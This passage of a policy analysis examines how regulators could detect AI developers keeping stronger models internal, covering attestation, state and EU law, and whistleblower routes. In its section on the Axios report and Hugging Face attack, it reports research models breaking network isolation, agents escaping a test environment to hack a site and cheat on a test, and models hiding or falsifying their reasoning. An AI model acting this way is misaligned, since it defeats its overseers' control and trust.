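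To rule out B, a regulator would need something like Shavit's scheme, in which every relevant chip records the weights it holds. Comparing the hashes of those weights with the developer's list would work reasonably well for chips that serve finished models, because their weights stay the same for weeks. But a chip that is training a model changes the weights at every step, so it would keep producing hashes that aren't on the list. The developer would have to prove that each one belonged to a declared training run.

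One cryptographic approach is a proof of training, which shows that a given learning procedure, applied to given data, produced the final weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system from 2024 takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Other practical methods handle only very simple models or assume that an auditor can repeat the training.

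Rerunning a whole frontier training run would cost about as much as the original, but an auditor could rerun randomly chosen parts. The developer would publish hashes of the weights at regular intervals during the run and keep the data and settings for each interval. Suppose the developer declared a run of 1,000 intervals on certain chips, but the chips spent 50 of those intervals training model B. If the auditor reran 59 randomly chosen intervals, it would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50 false ones. Those should fail to reproduce, even after allowing for rounding. At the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's training cost, the 59 reruns would cost about $23 million.

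Liang and colleagues prove a model's test result, which avoids the computation needed to prove each step. The developer first commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer then generates a zero-knowledge proof of how well the model predicts the text. With up to 512 tokens of text, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the model's main operations but not every part of a complete proof.

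If this method can reach frontier scale, OpenAI could use it to prove a base model's perplexity on an auditor's text without handing over the weights. This would address the complaint that outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's perplexity figures. But a developer could also commit to a weaker checkpoint and give a valid proof of its worse score.

Attesting the whole fleet would also be awkward for research. Apple's servers run a fixed service without remote access, general logging or debugging tools. A research team changes its code every day and needs such tools to find out why a training run failed. A regulator might let researchers run any code as long as the hardware recorded the weights, but it would then have to make sure that their code couldn't interfere with the recording.

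A LessWrong post, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, proposes running an openly available language model in an enclave to repeatedly check a lab's internal practices. Such a program could read a developer's confidential records of internal inference and report only the share that came from unreleased models. If the records were complete, the regulator would get the figure it needed without seeing the developer's research plans.

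Attestable hopes that labs and governments will use its proofs to show one another how they operate AI. Its chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, told CTech, "We mathematically prove what everyone does" (*RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*). But a proof can cover only the computations that someone submits, so it would cover everything a developer does only if the developer had no other machines.

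Apple's list of hardware has the same limit. Apple keeps a permanent record of every Private Cloud Compute machine in Google's data centres. It needs the list to exclude tampered machines, and an unlisted machine is harmless to users because their devices won't send it any data. But a regulator looking for a hidden model needs to find the unlisted machines, because a developer would run the model on one of those.

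The hidden training run in the compute balance needed only a tiny share of the world's chips, and using the finished model would take far fewer. A developer could rent machines through an affiliate or keep older chips that don't support attestation. If the developer makes its own chips, the regulator also can't check the register against an outside manufacturer's sales records. To find undeclared machines, the regulator would need the legal power to demand leases, electricity bills and site visits.

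## California, New York, Illinois and the European Union: what regulators may demand to see

A regulator can demand leases, electricity bills or site visits only if a law allows it. The laws that cover frontier AI developers rely mostly on documents that developers write about themselves. California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar acts, and the European Union has its AI Act, with a Code of Practice that developers can sign and follow to comply. Legislators wrote these laws to prevent disasters and misuse, not to spread access to AI, but all of them cover at least some models that outsiders can't use. A regulator enforcing a sharing rule would need to know whether the required filings would reveal a stronger internal model, and whether it could check a developer's denial that one exists.

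### Which models the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The definition does not depend on release, so a model that only staff use can count.

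The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. A variant of a model that is already above the threshold also counts, however little extra training it needed.

A more efficient training method could keep a strong model outside these laws. If a new method cut the compute needed for training to a fifth, the secret run in the earlier compute example would need only 10^26 operations, and the acts cover only models trained with more than that. The definition also doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model, so a small model distilled from a larger one might fall below the threshold. In New York, the model must also be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A developer that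 trained a model in Texas and let only its California staff use it could argue that New York's act doesn't apply.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts in 2025 and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public or commercial release. The three state acts leave less room for that reading because they define deployment as making a model available to a third party, and they don't count giving it to an outside evaluator. A developer therefore must publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model. Separate, confidential filings cover internal use.

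Federal policy once came closer to requiring the data needed for compute accounting. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on planned training runs of that size. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

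### What developers must file

Under all three acts, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois' emergency management agency. They are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In New York and Illinois, the developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule, but in California it can set one itself and inform the office in writing.

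The acts define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An internal model might be much better than the public one at AI research or business strategy without raising these risks much. The developer could then file an honest summary that omits the difference.

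The state also receives the developer's conclusions without the test results behind them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds no independent way to verify these summaries under either California's act or New York's. Both acts require developers to publish a framework explaining how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report. In the paper's example, a company assesses a system in January and then fine-tunes it every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to trigger a disclosure.

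A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. It can't avoid assessments altogether, because its framework must cover internal use and the state can penalise it for not following that framework. But the developer writes the framework, and could require a full assessment for only a few models. Having to summarise assessments therefore creates the same incentive not to test that a sharing rule would create for a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

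Incident reports could also reveal an unreleased model, because the states' reporting forms must cover whether the incident involved internal use. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. However, few incidents qualify, because the definition requires death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's models attacked real websites during tests, and those attacks alone would not have qualified.

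New York also requires large developers to register, and so does Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's act has no such requirement. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, which do not identify its models, but the act also requires it to contain "all the information required by the office". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act gives the department broad powers to make and enforce rules. The office could try to use these powers to require a list of models in internal use, though a developer might object that the legislature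 intended the statement to cover only company details.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins gives the same amounts for Illinois. A developer that filed four false summaries in a year could be fined up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, if each counted as a separate violation. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $10 million every 1.75 hours. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit might deter a company more than the fine.

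Only the state attorneys general can seek these fines. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A rival that suspected a developer of hiding a model would have to persuade the state to act.

### Illinois' annual audit

Illinois is the only state that requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, public reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying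 and note-taking.

This could reveal a hidden model. To find out whether a developer reviewed the risks before using a model extensively, an auditor has to know which models staff use. A careful auditor would ask for an inventory and compare it with records of internal inference. But the act doesn't require the auditor to run a matched evaluation or look for undeclared machines, and a developer could dispute whether its inference logs are reasonably necessary. The auditor also reports only whether the developer has "substantially complied", so a developer might pass even if its inventory omits a model.

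The state may learn less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the authorities. The authorities can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still remove trade secrets and security information. A company could plausibly call the existence of an unannounced model a trade secret, and so hide from the state a model that the auditor knows about.

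A year between audits is also long compared with the 60-day lag in the earlier examples. If staff started using a new model just after an audit, the company could be about ten months past the deadline for sharing it by the time of the next one. The quarterly summaries fill some of this gap, but nobody independent checks them between audits.

Federal rules may eventually replace parts of this system. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must designate any federal requirements it considers equivalent to or stricter than its own, including for audits, and complying with those could satisfy the Illinois rules. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of whether a similar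 arrangement would work there. Government licensing would give auditors a reason to be thorough even when the developer that chooses and pays them would prefer a less thorough audit.

### The European Union

European regulators have stronger powers than the American states, but it is less clear whether those powers apply to a model the developer keeps to itself. The AI Act covers AI systems put into service for a company's "own use", but its duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, which treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff normally use a model through tools connected to the company's computers, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would cover most general-purpose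 models in real internal use.

The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could say that its research assistant fits this exclusion. A regulator could answer that a model which writes training data for the next product is essential to that product. The act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development wouldn't qualify. They note that key boundaries remain untested.

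Even if the act applies, developers write much less about internal models than about public ones. Under the Code of Practice, they submit a detailed report when they place a model on the market. For a model used only internally, the main document is a general framework describing how the company handles risk. Measure 7.1 of the Code, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires a model report to describe how the model has been used, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A report on Mythos 5 would therefore have to explain how the model helped to build others, but Measure 7.1 would not require the report to mention that researchers also used a stronger model.

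The AI Act's compute threshold could give an earlier warning. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The notice can arrive months before a release, and the threshold would cover the more efficient secret training run that the state acts miss. But the duty to notify applies only if the act covers the model, and under Recital 97 that is uncertain for a model that never leaves the company.

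Once the European Commission knows about a covered model, it can demand documents, test the model through an API or ask for its source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could pay up to $600 million, compared with a total of $10 million in New York for four false summaries.

These powers are useful mainly against models the Commission already knows about. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator can't demand information about a model until it shows that the law covers the model, but can't show this without the information. They find the same problem in a bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but the department would need to know which companies to ask. The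 bill would also ban unapproved deployment, but only when a model left the developer's custody, so a company could use a powerful model internally for years without triggering the ban.

### Could the authority find the stronger model?

| Law | Could the authority learn that a stronger model exists? | Could it check a denial? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only if a risk summary or incident report mentions it | The act gives the state no power to test models or inspect a developer's records |
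| New York | As in California, but the office might also require a list of models | It can penalise a false filing, but the summaries contain no test data |
| Illinois | The auditor probably could, though the state might see only a redacted report | The auditor could check company records but has no duty to search for other machines |
| European Union | Yes, if the act covers the model and the developer gives notice | The Commission can test a model it knows about |

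Kwon and Casper contrast this with other dangerous industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a drug. An inspector with similar access to an AI company could look at the models running on the company's machines without first knowing their names.

### Charnock and colleagues' disclosure table

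Part of the weakness is that neither SB 53 nor the Code of Practice specifies which facts about internal models a developer should disclose. Charnock and colleagues, who identify this gap, propose a table of questions in four categories. Several of the questions would help a regulator enforce a sharing rule.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Use under a sharing rule |
|---|---|---|
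| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, and how their abilities differ in areas such as cyber offence; benchmark scores; share of internal inference | Shows whether there is a gap worth testing |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to training systems a human expert reviews | Shows whether a supposed experiment is in working use |
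| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls, and how the company tested them | Helps to judge whether a delay in sharing has a sincere security reason |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, and roughly how many employees have access and at what level of seniority | Shows whether a few insiders keep a model to themselves |

Charnock and colleagues pick four questions that developers should answer first, because the benefits are high and the burden is small. One is a broad question about how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public models. A truthful answer would give a regulator grounds to order a matched evaluation.

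*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) proposes that a developer write one internal-use report to satisfy California, New York and the European Code together. The developer would write a new report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model, and could generally cover only its most capable or most dangerous internal model. This would point the regulator to the right model at about the right time, though the developer would decide what counts as substantial.

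Charnock and colleagues accept that such reports are hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That may be true for safety reports, but under a sharing rule a developer that admitted to a better model would lose its lead, so it would gain much more from leaving the model out. As an encouraging example of outside checking, they cite METR's 2026 joint assessment of the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies let METR work with their strongest internal models, but no statute requires them to repeat the assessment.

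### Secrecy and confidential filings

Developers have reasonable objections to telling the authorities more. Competitors could learn a new way of working from a description of how staff use a model. Details of internal monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model avoid it. Frequent testing takes staff time and computing power. Charnock and colleagues also mention the risk that companies might stop examining their own practices closely if they had to publish what they found.

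As with computing figures, the proposed solution is to file the details confidentially and publish a summary. The state acts already exempt internal-use filings from public-records laws, but they don't require a public summary of each one. Maheshwari and colleagues would keep information about the risk of a malicious employee mainly in the confidential version.

For a sharing rule, the public version also has to disclose that the model exists, because people entitled to the best model can't request it if they don't know about it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers first tell regulators how an internal model relates to public ones, then publish this after a short delay. The delay could last as long as the lag the rule permits. After that, the developer would have to offer the model anyway and would have no legitimate reason to keep its existence secret.

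The agency that enforces sharing must also receive the filings. New York's office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's act expressly allows the state to forward incident and employee reports, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. If another agency enforced the sharing rule, legislators would have to give it access.

### No duty to share

None of the three state acts requires a developer to offer its best model, or any model, to anyone. The AI Act similarly regulates models that companies choose to supply or use. Existing duties could conflict with a sharing rule. If a developer's framework forbids releasing a model until certain safeguards work, and the sharing deadline arrives before they do, the developer would have to breach either the new rule or its own framework. California could fine it for breaching the framework. A sharing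 law would need to establish which duty takes priority.

A developer could also use the framework to bind itself, for example by promising outside access as a protection against catastrophic misuse of the model by its own staff. The attorney general could enforce that promise if it counted as part of the framework, but could not enforce the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

The federal government has so far influenced releases mainly by restricting them, as it did with Fable and GPT-5.6. An approval process would inform officials about the models developers want to release, but a developer that wanted to keep its best model private would have no reason to apply.

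### Deception and securities law

The three state acts could help indirectly because they ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a developer's framework. A summary that left out the riskiest internal model could break this rule, but a false claim that the public has the company's best model might not, unless it also misled people about catastrophic risk. The acts excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would protect a company that overlooked an experimental model.

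Federal consumer law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. A company that advertised its public model as the best it had ever trained, while its staff used a better one, would take a legal risk, but it could avoid that risk by calling the model its best on general sale. The law is more useful for claims about which model a customer is using. If a host sold access to Llama and secretly served a weaker model, customers could compare what they got with a specific promise.

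Securities law applies to what companies tell investors, and Anthropic has now sold shares to the public. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements about important facts and statements that mislead by leaving such facts out. But in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. A company that never discussed its internal models would therefore be much harder to challenge than one that falsely told investors it had no model better than its products.

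Investors are also unlikely to complain about a hidden model. Most securities cases begin when hidden bad news comes out and the share price falls. Revealing a model better than expected would probably raise the price, and the main losers would be shareholders who had already sold. The customers and rivals whom a sharing rule is meant to protect would have no claim as investors unless they had traded the shares.

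## The November 2026 Axios report: insiders, leaks and unexplained results as evidence

Few laws require a company to disclose its internal models, so outsiders may first learn of a stronger one from its staff or by accident. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than those they sold. Mathematical results, a cyberattack and exposed company files had already given outsiders evidence of such models.

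### What the sources claimed and what the companies confirmed

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes the sources as familiar with debates inside the two companies. Staff were discussing whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which outsiders would get limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

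The companies had already confirmed some of this on the record, in statements covered by unwire.hk (*Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出*, 2026) and Axios (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026; *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

| Claim by the sources | What the companies have said | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | OpenAI disclosed a model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra in September; Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August | The size of either gap in November |
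| The models are hard or impossible to control in internal tests | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model broke through its network isolation | How often this happens, and whether Anthropic's newest models do the same |
| Some models hide their reasoning or write a false account of it | Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" | Which models do this, and how often |
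| Both companies are debating whether to keep their best models internal | OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow releases; Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" | Whether either company will adopt such a policy |

OpenAI had therefore already admitted that its best model was ahead of its public one. Anthropic's admission is harder to reconcile with the sources, because the company had called Model 2 only "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5. Anthropic may have built something better since July, or the sources may have been comparing its internal models with the restricted Fable 5. They may also have exaggerated. A regulator couldn't use "far more powerful" to decide whether a gap exceeded the tolerance, because it isn't a score.

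The number of sources adds less support than it appears to. Someone who knows about a debate may not have used the model under discussion, and colleagues who attend the same meetings may all be repeating one person's impression. Business Today, unwire.hk and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* all relied on Axios for the central claim, so they don't independently confirm it.

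The sources may also have had motives to exaggerate. People who want training to stop have a reason to emphasise how powerful the models are. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a partisan blog post, repeats the charge that such warnings help the leading companies shut out competitors, and notes that the report came days after Anthropic sold shares to the public. However, some employees told Mills they feared their executives would put profit before safety, a message their employers would be unlikely to want to spread.

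### Mathematics by unreleased models

A mathematical proof is unusually good evidence of ability because outsiders can check it without access to the model. OpenAI was already publicising such results in spring 2026, when an internal model solved three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to *AI #162* on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. On 8 September it announced that the model it described as more powerful than Astra had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI claimed to have resolved a version with an outside force acting on the fluid.

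On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

OpenAI made its disclosure five days after it began releasing Astra. If a sharing rule had allowed a 60-day lag from 8 September, the lag would have expired on 7 November, but Mills still described the model as unreleased on 24 November. This is strong evidence of a delay, because OpenAI itself supplied the comparison with Astra. Outsiders can learn less from the manuscripts about the size of the gap. A model could produce 722 solutions by solving 10% of 7,220 problems or 1% of 72,200. To compare the model with Astra, an auditor would need to know how many problems it attempted and how much computing it used on each.

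Anthropic's best-known result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced on 20 November that he had found the proof with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof on 21 November, after running several independent checkers.

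*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians still don't fully understand the proof, and Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation leaves 13 hypotheses unproved. As of 2 December, the Clay Institute hadn't decided whether to award its prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But so many independent checks leave little reason to doubt that the proof is correct.

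It is less certain which model found the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Alpöge's announcement didn't specify the version of Claude. Mills calls it an unreleased research version. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Anthropic declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the proof. Lean can't identify which model wrote a proof, even if it confirms every step.

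Even if Alpöge did use an internal model, the proof is evidence of a gap only to the extent that a public model would have been less likely to find it. Suppose an expert had a 25% chance of success with a much stronger internal model and a 5% chance with the public one. The proof would then make the odds of such a gap five times higher. Nobody knows the real percentages, and Alpöge contributed years of expertise and guided Claude towards the right approach. Testers can't repeat the experiment with a public model because the solution is now public. An auditor could instead give both models unsolved problems.

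The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis showed how little outsiders knew about the strongest models. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035, according to a remark by AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The origin of an earlier result is better documented. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, credits "an unreleased research version of Claude" with progress on a related problem. The hypothesis concerns certain points called zeros, and the model raised the known minimum proportion that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. This confirms that Anthropic had an unreleased model capable of new research, but it doesn't show that the public models couldn't have done the same.

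Companies choose which results to publish, so the absence of results proves very little. When OpenAI's model solved the Erdős problems, Mowshowitz said that Anthropic had so far chosen not to show off its unreleased models in this way. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February.

### The Hugging Face attack and the Mythos files

OpenAI had less control over what outsiders learned in July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the hacking test they were taking. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI then admitted that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

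The attack is therefore good evidence that a stronger model existed by mid-July. Sol took part too, so the attack doesn't show how much the stronger model added. OpenAI was testing the models at the time, so the stronger one may not yet have been in working use. If it was an early version of Astra, the public got it about 54 days after the attack began, within a 60-day deadline. If OpenAI never released it, the company would have missed that deadline.

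Mythos became public through a leak. Fortune broke the story after someone found blog posts about the model in a publicly accessible data collection, according to the magazine's *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026). By late March, about a month after staff began using Mythos Preview, NDTV had repeated an Axios report that Anthropic had privately warned government officials about the model.

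The files revealed the model's existence before Anthropic announced it in April. They are weaker evidence of how good the model was, because companies write blog posts to impress readers. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) also reports that Anthropic never formally planned to make this version generally available, so the leak didn't prove that the company had withdrawn a finished product. Such a leak is less likely for a model like Model 2, because companies don't prepare launch material for models they don't plan to launch.

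### Legal protection for people who report

A regulator can't rely on misplaced files, but it can make it safer for employees to come forward. The main reporting routes for AI companies' staff have different conditions.

| Route | Who can use it | What the report must concern | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
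| The European AI Office's online reporting tool | People with a professional link to a developer, anonymously if they wish | A suspected breach of the AI Act | Open since November 2025; European whistleblower protection covers such reports from August 2026 |
| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security failure, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 |

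SB 53 forbids developers to punish covered employees for reporting or to use contracts to stop them. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The act doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, so Mills' sources couldn't rely on it. It also doesn't cover a researcher who uses a hidden model every day but has no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law is broader and protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to the authorities.

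An employee in San Francisco can use the European tool, but may struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer. The federal bill would fill some of these gaps. Employees could seek reinstatement and double back pay after retaliation, and couldn't sign these rights away. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

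All three routes have the same weakness when applied to a sharing rule. Keeping a better model private does not break current law and does not necessarily endanger the public. The rule would have to make concealment a breach that staff can report, and it should protect anyone who knows about the model, including contractors who run the machines.

Confidentiality agreements also depend on this point. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law. An employee who revealed an internal model today might have no breach to report, and so no immunity. Financial pressure can also keep employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.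 OpenAI then dropped the terms.

An employer may also influence when staff speak. Alpöge found his proof late on 15 November and messaged Anthropic's chief executive to ask about announcing it, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. He published five days later, the day after the company's shares began trading. In a note quoted by Hindustan Times, he wrote that "there was a constraint to respect", but he didn't explain what it was. An employee who wanted to make an accusation, rather than announce a success as Alpöge did, would probably face more resistance.

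### The chance that someone reports

Suppose n people know about a hidden model, and each independently reports it with probability p within a year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p for AI companies. If it were 0.2%, for example, the chance would be 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%, with 1,000 informed people, and about 6% with 30.

A year is much longer than the rule's 60-day lag. If reports are equally likely throughout the year, the chance of one within 60 days is only 28% for the larger group. The formula also assumes that one person's decision doesn't affect another's, but colleagues share the same managers, contracts and news. Staff may stay silent in most years because they trust or fear the company, until a scandal prompts many of them to speak at once. If p is 0.02% in nine years out of ten and 1.82% in the tenth, the average is still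 0.2%, but the reports cluster in a few years.

| People who know | Report within a year | Report within 60 days | Report within a year, if reports cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86% | 28% | 26% |
| 30 | 6% | 1% | 5% |

Clustering greatly reduces the advantage of a large group. In most years even 1,000 people would probably stay silent, and in a bad year the regulator would get about 18 reports when it needed only one. Each person in a large group may also assume that someone else will report.

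The Axios report is hard to reconcile with the simple formula. With 1,000 informed people and a p of 0.2%, the expected number of reports is two a year, and two dozen would be almost impossible. The two companies may have far more than 1,000 informed people, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. People are also more likely to talk when a journalist approaches them and promises anonymity than to file a legal complaint on their own. A regulator could therefore contact staff instead of waiting for them to come forward.

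A developer could respond by restricting its best model to a small group. For 30 people to give the same 86% chance as 1,000, each would need a p of about 6.5%, more than 30 times as high. But a model that only 30 people can use directly is less useful to the company. This drawback will shrink if AI agents take over most of the research, since a few people could then direct thousands of agents. However, more people may know about a model than use it, because engineers notice which jobs occupy the chips and accountants see the bills.

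Information can also get out through staff who move to rivals. California doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers can change companies easily. If this raised p from 0.2% to 0.3%, the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 86% to 95% for 1,000 people, but only from 6% to 9% for 30. A rival would have a strong motive to pass the information on, but it would risk a lawsuit over trade secrets and might prefer to use what it had learned quietly. A sharing law could address this by letting rivals report in confidence without liability.

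### What a regulator can do with a tip

Some reports will be wrong. An employee might mistake an unfinished checkpoint for a model in regular use, or report Mythos 5 as a secret model without realising that the publicly available Fable 5 has the same weights. Other people may invent a model out of a grudge or to damage a competitor.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a model, and a 20% chance of a false or mistaken report in any year, whether or not the company is hiding one. If 1,000 people would know about the model, a report raises the regulator's estimate from 10% to about 33%, which would justify an inspection but not a fine. A year without reports lowers it from 10% to 1.5%. If only 30 people would know, a report raises the estimate to just 12%, and a year without reports lowers it only to 9.5%. A lack of reports is therefore reassuring only if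 many people would have known about the model and felt safe enough to report it.

A report is also more useful if it gives the model's internal name, the team that uses it or the machines it runs on, because an inspector can then look for a specific model. A claim that the company has "something much better" gives the inspector little to look for.

After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK. A hearing could establish which employees had used the models and what they had seen. Legislators could not measure the gap between the models from testimony alone; they would need a matched evaluation.

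A regulator would therefore need the right to inspect a company after a credible tip, which current laws mostly don't provide. It should be able to order the company to preserve its weights and logs immediately, because an engineer can delete a model file in minutes. An independent evaluator could then examine the model on the company's premises, which would limit the harm to the company if the tip was false.

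The regulator should also be able to question staff under legal protection. If it interviewed all 30 people who knew about a model, and each had a 10% chance of revealing it, the regulator would have about a 96% chance of learning of the model, compared with 6% from a year of waiting. That chance would be lower if the company's lawyers had prepared them all to give the same answer. To find these people, the inspector could ask for the list of accounts with access to the model named in the tip.
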